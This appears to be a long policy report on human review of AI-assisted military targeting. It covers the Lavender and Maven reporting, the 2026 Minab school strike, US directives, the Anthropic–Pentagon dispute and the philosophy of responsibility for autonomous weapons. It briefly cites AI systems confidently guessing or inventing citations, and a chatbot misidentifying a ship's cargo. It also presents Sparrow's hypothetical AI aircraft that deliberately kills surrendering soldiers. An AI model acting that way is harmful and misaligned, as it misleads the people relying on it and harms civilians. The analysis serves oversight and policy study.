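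In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. The inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognize a false alarm. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't easily consult anyone with a wider view. The Tornado's identification signal probably wasn't working. The crew could have held their fire, and the inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the plane if they had. But they believed a missile was coming at them and had little to go on besides the software's label.

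### Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried review concern Lavender, software that Israel has used in Gaza to search for suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, and reported that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had reportedly approved this practice after checking a sample and finding that the software was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

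The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the way officers used Lavender reflected how much doubt Israel's commanders were willing to accept.

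Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records. If the 20-second figure is right, the check could catch a woman the software had marked as a man, but not a man it had wrongly marked as a militant. At a 10 percent error rate, 37,000 names would include 3,700 mistakes, mostly men wrongly marked as militants. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the errors came more from policy than from haste, and a more careful reviewer wouldn't have changed much because she would have applied the same rules and accepted the same level of doubt.

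### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, was a much larger test. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Staff can also use it to plan strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

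Maven saves a great deal of labor. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which 20 people using it matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). But some of the people it replaced might have noticed mistakes. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy was below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, the Air Force Times reports. Those figures are too old to be a good guide to the version used in Iran.

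The Pentagon hasn't published how many people reviewed the targets or for how long, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 1,000 targets arrive in a day and 20 reviewers are on duty at all hours. If one reviewer handles each target, they have about 29 minutes for each. With five reviewers on duty, they have about 7 minutes. That might be enough to notice that a building is listed in the file as a hospital, but it's little time to find and compare satellite images.

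The number of errors left after review depends on how many the software makes and what share the reviewers catch:

| Wrong targets among the 1,000 | Missed if reviewers catch 90% | Missed if reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 2 | 10 |
| 100 (10%) | 10 | 50 |

Better software doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through if reviewers miss a proportionally larger share of them. If the error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent while the reviewers' catch rate falls from 90 percent to 50, ten errors in every 1,000 decisions get through both before and after. Something like this could happen even to conscientious reviewers, because rare things are hard to spot. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7 percent of them when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only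 one image in 100 did.

Reviewers also reject good targets. If they wrongly reject 5 percent of the 980 good ones, the force loses 49 targets to avoid 18 mistakes. That may be very worthwhile if the mistakes would have been strikes on schools. But a commander can count the missed targets and can't see the harm that reviewers prevented, so she may press them to approve more.

A staff can prepare a target list long before a war, so a large number of strikes on one day doesn't prove that review was rushed. If the same 20 people had spent 30 eight-hour days on the list, they would have had almost five hours for each target. But the extra time wouldn't help them catch a mistake that appears in everything they consult.

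### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor, writing on November 26, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Torpey (*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. In April, Crootof (*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, 2026) reported at least 175 dead.

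An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the site. By July, however, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. They were still unpublished on November 26. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

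Their accounts agree on the central mistake. The school building had once been part of a neighboring Iranian base, and American officers created the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times (2026) reported this in March as a preliminary finding of the military's investigation.

According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays Los Angeles Times reporting, an intelligence analyst had flagged the change years earlier, in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database, and the images they relied on were seven years old.

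Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly prompted staff to re-verify old intelligence before the Minab school strike, and that officials had ignored the prompts for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) also reports cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Torpey cites officials involved in the Pentagon's review who listed overreliance on AI among several preventable failures.

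How much AI contributed to the deadly school strike in Iran is disputed. Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, but that doesn't establish that the school was one of them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people.

These accounts can all be true. A staff with paper maps would have made the same mistake if it had trusted the same record, and American forces have made comparable ones. Crootof cites a strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Software may still have contributed by letting the force attack so many places before anyone rechecked the targets, or by making an old record look more reliable than it was. The published evidence doesn't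 establish how much either mattered.

The case is worrying for anyone who relies on human review, because people did review this building. Public sources showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information who didn't compare old and new images had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A reviewer who checks the software's target against the database it came from will find a match even if the database is out of date.

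US doctrine includes a separate, optional step called target vetting, in which someone checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has said publicly whether the Minab target was vetted.

### The ship that nobody boarded

In another case, people did catch the mistake. Earlier in 2026, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the material. CNN reported this from four unnamed sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the intelligence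 report had "almost started a war" and called it "entirely false".

Officials caught the error, but only after the analyst had accepted the chatbot's answer and it had passed through the reporting system to forces who were getting ready to act on it. CNN didn't explain how officials discovered the error, so it's unclear whether a routine check caught it or someone happened to ask the right question. The type of operation also helped, because a boarding party takes time to prepare and a commander can recall it until it reaches the ship. A mistake in a missile's coordinates leaves much less time between the order and the damage.

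By the time the report reached a commander, it presumably looked like any other intelligence report. An officer who knows that a sentence came from a chatbot can ask what it was based on, but if the sentence appears under an analyst's name, she may assume that the analyst has already checked.

### Showing sources and doubts

One remedy is to show reviewers each claim's source, its age and the software's confidence level. In Minab, a "last image seven years old" label beside the target could have prompted someone to look again. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform did display warnings of that kind, and people clicked past them. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made people verify the output for themselves worked better.

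Software can flag uncertain output only if it detects the uncertainty, and language models sometimes produce a guess instead of indicating that the answer is uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a model that cites a nonexistent article and attributes it to a real author or journal. An analyst who recognizes the name may not look the article up.

How often a model guesses can matter more than how many questions it can answer. Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 questions about ships' cargo and guesses on 60 percent of the other 20. It will give 12 wrong answers, mixed in with 80 right ones that may sound just as confident. A second model that can answer only 60 of the questions but guesses on 5 percent of the other 40 will give 2 wrong answers and leave 38 blank. An analyst might prefer the second model because she can see from the blanks where to look. A headquarters would have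 to measure these rates on its own kind of questions before choosing a model.

### Re-checks that nobody can skip

A stronger remedy is to require someone to confirm each target with recent information before it reaches the approval stage. If 300 of 1,000 targets were based on old images and each re-check took half an hour, the work would take 150 hours, or seven and a half hours for 20 people. The United States and Israel chose when the war with Iran would begin, so they could have done this beforehand.

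A fixed rule works less well once the fighting has started, because a missile launcher may drive away during the half hour. A force could let a senior officer waive the re-check if she gives a written reason, which would also leave a record of how often officers waive it. It makes most sense to apply the rule strictly to buildings, which don't move and may have civilians inside.

Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and flag any that the public map labels as a school, according to The Decoder. This would give the reviewer a source outside the military's own files. But an enemy could add a false school to a public map to protect an ammunition depot, so a person should examine each flagged site, and the software shouldn't remove the target automatically.

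Connecting the databases would help at least as much. The main US target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing problems with the system. The analyst's 2019 note might have been enough if it had appeared in the target's file.

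### Training and staffing

The West Point results suggest that officers can learn to resist bad advice, but training probably has to include practice in recognizing the machine's failures. The Patriot crew in 2003 knew how to operate their system but hadn't practiced recognizing its false alarms. Horowitz and Kahn's results are also a reason to be wary of short courses, since the people who followed the AI most readily were those who knew a little about it.

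Armed forces could test their reviewers the way airports test baggage screeners. Airport software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of ordinary luggage, and supervisors record how many the screeners spot. A headquarters could plant wrong targets in its review queue, with safeguards to remove them before any strike. Reviewers would then see errors often enough to keep looking for them, and the commander would learn whether they catch 90 percent or 50 percent. The planted errors would have to include outdated records and other faulty information given to both the software and the reviewer, or the test would overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

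More reviewers would allow more time for each target, but experienced ones are scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. A second reviewer also adds little if she consults the same file and knows that a colleague has already approved the target. It would be better to give her different sources and hide the first verdict until she has reached her own.

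Reviewers also need to be free to say no without damaging their careers. Petrov's superiors first praised him and then, by his account, reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log. A commander can make refusal easier by requiring a reason for approvals as well as rejections, so that approving a target isn't quicker than rejecting it. Approving strikes in advance, for a whole area or a period of hours, needs even more care because nobody will review each strike.

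Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward. He told O'Connor that the mistakes he had studied often came from unchallenged assumptions, which AI can repeat faster. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Palantir may now offer more of these tools, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company has a new focus on civilian protection. But a force that doesn't investigate its strikes can't tell whether such tools work, or whether its reviewers miss more errors when the target list is long.

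## What do law and policy require today?

A commander who cuts her review team to save time may not be breaking any rule. Officials often promise a "human in the loop", as Major General Claude did after the Air Force's trials, but the documents that bind them use the phrase much less often. It doesn't appear in Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons. US policy has used it only in relation to nuclear weapons.

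### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from 2018 explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A person does not have to steer the weapon or approve each shot, since a commander can also exercise judgment earlier, when deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

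Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 text. A flexible standard suits a department that has both ship's guns and long-range bombers, but it is hard to say what would violate it.

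Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as such a group, but a type of vessel doesn't.

Suppose the officer guarding the drifting ship picks out the three approaching boats and launches a drone at them. The drone is still semi-autonomous if it selects which boat to hit first and when. It is autonomous if she launches it to attack any militia patrol boat it finds. She doesn't have to approve the semi-autonomous drone's strike, which may come an hour after she chose the three boats, so "semi-autonomous" doesn't mean the same as "human in the loop", though people often treat the terms as synonyms.

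### Two reviews and their exceptions

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon at each of the directive's two reviews. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that programmers can correct unwanted behavior quickly. If the algorithms, the targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially, the approval process starts again.

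The Department of Defense also requires tests "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". These tests are harder than any the Air Force has described for its planning tools in Las Vegas. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". According to the directive's glossary, this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets.

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Supervised defenses such as ships' guns are also exempt, as are supervised systems that protect deployed drones. The officer's order to ram uncrewed boats near the ship might qualify as supervised defense while she can watch the drones and stop them, but that would be harder to argue once she lost contact. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too. A system that jams a boat's radar by itself might therefore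 need no senior review, although the boat's government could treat the jamming as the first shot.

In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews, and the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver. The public knows little about how the reviews work in practice. Nine months after the revision, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about them. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, or to police and border agencies.

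### Software that only advises

The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover software that drafts courses of action or ranks targets for a staff, unless the software is part of a weapon. A drone that picks its own target among a dozen boats may need six signatures from senior officials, while a program that suggests a thousand targets in a day needs none under this directive, as long as people pass the targets on.

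NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific tests for it. This is too broad, because the directive requires testing of AI inside weapons, but the criticism is fair for chatbots and planning tools. Those tools fall under the ethical principles the department adopted for its AI in 2020, which call for personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible. The principles don't specify who must check a target or for how long.

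CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The proposal addresses a real gap, since a database error can determine what gets hit long before anyone launches a missile, as probably happened at the school in Minab. But the reviews were designed for a modest number of weapons that change slowly. If they covered every map and database in the chain, three officials would have to approve every substantial change a programmer made. A rule limited to software that nominates targets would be easier to apply.

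### New orders in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up AI adoption across the department. One of its main projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under that policy, the main limit on how the Pentagon uses a model is the law, which permits a good deal.

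President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to finish it and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so this report quotes the January 2023 version. By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days.

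The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might emphasize. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That definition is closer to a human on the loop than in it. The only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors care little about it. Commanders remain accountable under the memorandum, but the sentence on accountability is about free speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not who approves a strike.

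Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter published by his office against a rewrite that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already drafted a version of the annual defense bill that, according to Liang, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make the requirement more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also log failures and near misses, which would provide some of the missing evidence about reviewers' mistakes. The same draft endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

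The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. On December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both chambers' bills. The Senate committee's provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the bill that Congress passes and the president signs.

On September 30, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a proposed headquarters for drones and robots. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo Vincent obtained, Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass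 a law. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange". Other rules determine who approves an attack. The command's name isn't evidence that the Pentagon plans to take commanders out of the loop, though a command with this mission will have reasons to want fewer approvals.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The "any lawful use" policy led to a public fight in February 2026. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, refused contract changes that would have removed limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and he didn't reject them in principle.

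The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. But it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions, and Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Many agencies were still using Claude in September, when the dispute was in federal court.

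According to their public statements, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic wanted Claude to choose and attack targets alone in 2026, but they disagreed about who would decide when that changed. The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a government but not a software company, and that a force that buys from five vendors can't fight under a different set of rules for each. Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may know its product's failures better than the buyer does, and that requiring use to be "lawful" is a weak safeguard when no US law or policy bans fully autonomous weapons.

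The Pentagon could have responded to Anthropic's refusal by buying from another company, so Anthropic's limits alone didn't take the decision away from the government. Dependence is a greater worry once a model is built into a system such as Maven, because replacing it during a war could be slow. NSPM-11 addresses this by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

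OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. A clause it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but not human control over each attack, the clause may prohibit less than it appears to.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises to keep humans in control concern nuclear launch. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had said this together. The statement was political, and it neither defined control nor provided for inspections.

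In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States went further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president can fully control a launch and still act on a false alarm. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov caught in 1983 came from the warning system, before any decision to launch.

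Guidance issued alongside Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, turned this promise into a prohibition. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", so the prohibition has apparently lapsed, unless the new classified annex or some other order repeats it. The defense law for fiscal year 2025 still contains a milder statement of US policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

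The Senate committee's draft would add a firm ban on using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang notes that the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the committee's draft, software could still choose the missiles' targets and rank the options a president sees.

Britain and France joined the United States in 2022 in promising to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to nuclear decisions. Russia has made no equally clear public pledge. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, and Russian officers have indicated that it still exists. Most accounts say duty officers in a bunker had to take the last step. India's doctrine reserves the decision for civilian political leaders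 but doesn't mention AI. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

### Britain, NATO and China

Outside nuclear policy, other governments' wording is about as flexible as Washington's.

| Document | What it asks for | Status |
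|---|---|---|
| UK defense AI policy, 2022 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | National policy |
| NATO principles for AI, 2021 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Political commitment by members |
| China's paper for the UN talks, 2018 | Limits on weapons that no person controls at any stage or can stop | Proposal |

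The British government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. But under its policy, human involvement can mean either real-time supervision or limits that someone sets beforehand. The officer's two-hour order to her drones would arguably meet that standard. NATO's principles apply to AI in general, including planning software, so they are broader and vaguer than Directive 3000.09. Members apply them through their own rules.

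In 2018 China supported what appears to be a stricter policy, a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the features it listed for such weapons included a complete absence of human control from start to finish, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and an ability to evolve beyond what people expect. A drone that can be switched off might therefore fall outside the ban. The ban would also leave China free to develop the weapons. In a 2021 paper, China asked governments to keep weapons under human control but did not specify how much control that requires.

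### What the laws of war ask of planners

The laws of war apply whether or not a weapon is autonomous, and they cover people who use planning software. The fullest statement of the rules on attack is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic rules as binding.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

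If a militia boat armed with missiles is sailing among a fishing fleet, the principle of distinction allows an attack only on that boat. Proportionality requires the officer to weigh the threat to her ship against the likely deaths among the fishermen, and the law gives no formula for doing so. Precautions may require her to wait ten minutes for the boats to separate, if the ship can survive the wait. A staff that accepts a program's ranking of targets still has all these duties.

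What is feasible depends on time and equipment, so the duty is lighter for a crew under missile attack than for a staff preparing targets before a war. Better software could make the duty heavier. If a program can compare a target with recent satellite images in seconds, a staff that skips the check will find it harder to argue that it wasn't feasible.

Lawyers disagree about whether these rules require a human decision on each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argues that the duties fall on people, who can't fulfill them unless they can foresee what a weapon will hit. In 2021 it called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and for limits on where and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate. The Pentagon's law of war manual also states that the law binds people and not weapons, but concludes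 that a commander can make the legal judgment beforehand and then use a weapon that selects targets by itself, if she has good reason to expect lawful results.

Whether an officer has met her legal duties depends largely on how much counts as one attack. Suppose there are no civilians within 10 km when she gives her drones their order at 18:00, but an uncrewed research boat approaches at 19:15. If the whole two-hour mission is one attack, she made a reasonable judgment at the start, but if each ramming is a separate attack, nobody checked this target. The duty to cancel an attack is also hard to apply if the radio link is down, because the mistake may not become apparent to anyone.

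The Pentagon's reading fits the text better for short, narrow tasks, since the Protocol requires precautions from those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, and doesn't require fresh approval before every shot. It is much less convincing for a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for days, because the commander's judgment would rest on facts that have changed. The Red Cross's call for new rules also suggests the existing ones leave room for dispute.

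### The UN talks

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They work by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others want. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026, but they didn't decide whether the agreement would be binding. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for a binding treaty by 2026.

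Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments have argued for years about the word "control". The United States has resisted it because it could imply that someone must be able to direct the weapon after launch. The think tank CNAS (2023) describes "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a centerpiece of the US position at the UN.

Support for action is broad in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions don't need consensus but also don't bind governments. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up further consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States joined the opponents when an Assembly committee voted on another resolution in November 2025.

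The group's mandate scheduled its last sessions for March and late summer 2026, with the review conference scheduled for November. A new protocol adopted by a conference takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and only for the states that join. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and if the main military powers declined to join one, their weapons would remain under the current rules.

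## If machines planned better than people, who should decide?

Most of today's rules on human control date from a time when people planned better than machines, and a treaty signed now could outlast that advantage. Suppose a navy has tried a planning program alongside its ordinary staffs for several years, in similar operations against enemies who worked hard to fool both. For every hundred operations, the results were:

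| Planner | Missions that succeeded | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Human staffs | 70 | 30 |
| Program | 90 | 12 |

No real program has a record like this. The Air Force's trials counted viable plans, not deaths. If a program did have such a record, and there was good reason to expect it to continue, some arguments for having a human decide would weaken, while others would barely change.

The argument that a human catches errors would get weaker. An officer who approves every plan has no effect on the results. If she rejects ten of every hundred plans at random and her staff replaces them, the navy succeeds in 88 missions instead of 90 and kills about 14 civilians instead of 12. Her rejections save civilians only if the rejected plans would have killed more than 0.3 civilians each on average, two and a half times the program's usual rate. She might be able to pick out such plans if she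 has information the program lacks, and the navy could test her on old plans whose results it knows.

Other arguments for having a person decide don't depend on her catching the machine's mistakes. Someone may have to answer for the deaths, only some people have the right to order them, and killing a person on a machine's decision may be wrong in itself. People who plan attacks would also still have legal duties, although governments can change the law.

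### What it costs to refuse

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In his view, a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It can have better sensors, combine more information in less time, and operate without fear or anger. It need not distort new evidence to fit existing beliefs, as people under stress often do. It could also report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

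Arkin's evidence about people comes largely from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating civilians, for example by kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

Many of Arkin's reasons apply better to a patrol than to a headquarters, because most planners aren't under fire. He also thought that motives such as revenge were alien to AI and would probably remain so. That is less certain for language models, which learn from human writing, including accounts of revenge. But the test case doesn't depend on his reasons, because it assumes that the program does better than people.

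Riesen (2022), in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that armed forces have an obligation, unless something outweighs it, to develop weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, partly to spare soldiers the psychological and moral damage of killing. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* argues that using such weapons to protect American troops is a moral imperative. In the test case, a navy that keeps its human staffs kills 18 more civilians and fails in 20 more missions in every hundred operations. Anyone who wants the navy to keep them needs a reason strong enough to justify those additional deaths and failures.

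The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks ordinary soldiers are the wrong standard for judging machines. He points out in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that a force that negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse itself by showing that others kill three. That is true, but a commander who has to use one planner or the other isn't making an excuse when she picks the one that kills fewer people.

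Sparrow also considers whether civilians in a war zone might prefer the machine. He replies that their consent would mean little, because the force threatens them either way. His argument is a good reason not to treat their preference as permission for the war, but a weaker reason to ignore it when choosing how to fight.

### The responsibility gap

Twelve civilians still die in the program's hundred operations, and their families may want to know who is responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that for some machines the answer is nobody. He reasoned as follows:

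1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to her.
3. A machine that keeps learning while people use it can act in ways that neither of them could have predicted.
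4. Neither therefore has enough control over those actions, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns a building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. Matthias didn't think expert supervision would generally solve the problem, because people often use such machines where no expert is available, or where the machine has more information than a supervisor or acts faster than one could.

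An outcome can be unpredictable without being uncontrolled. If a dog's owner knows that it bites, she is responsible for letting it loose, even if she can't predict which visitor it will bite. Likewise, the commander in the test case is responsible for the risk she takes in choosing the program, because she knows roughly how many civilians will die, even though she can't tell which ones.

Responsibility would be harder to assign if the machine did something nobody had accepted as a risk. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

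Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks a force owes its enemies at least this much, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then considers who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills, and rules out each candidate. The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong target, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander's orders influenced the machine but didn't determine what it chose. The machine can't be responsible because responsibility implies that punishment is possible, and punishing something that can't suffer makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody can fairly be held responsible for those deaths.

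In "Killer Robots," Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make their own decisions but are too young to be held responsible for them. The comparison also supports critics of his claim that no one can fairly be held responsible for what such weapons do. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them in combat. He was responsible for that decision even though he hadn't controlled everything the children did. A commander could similarly be held responsible for sending out a machine whose behavior she had no good reason to trust.

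### Can commanders, designers or states fill the gap?

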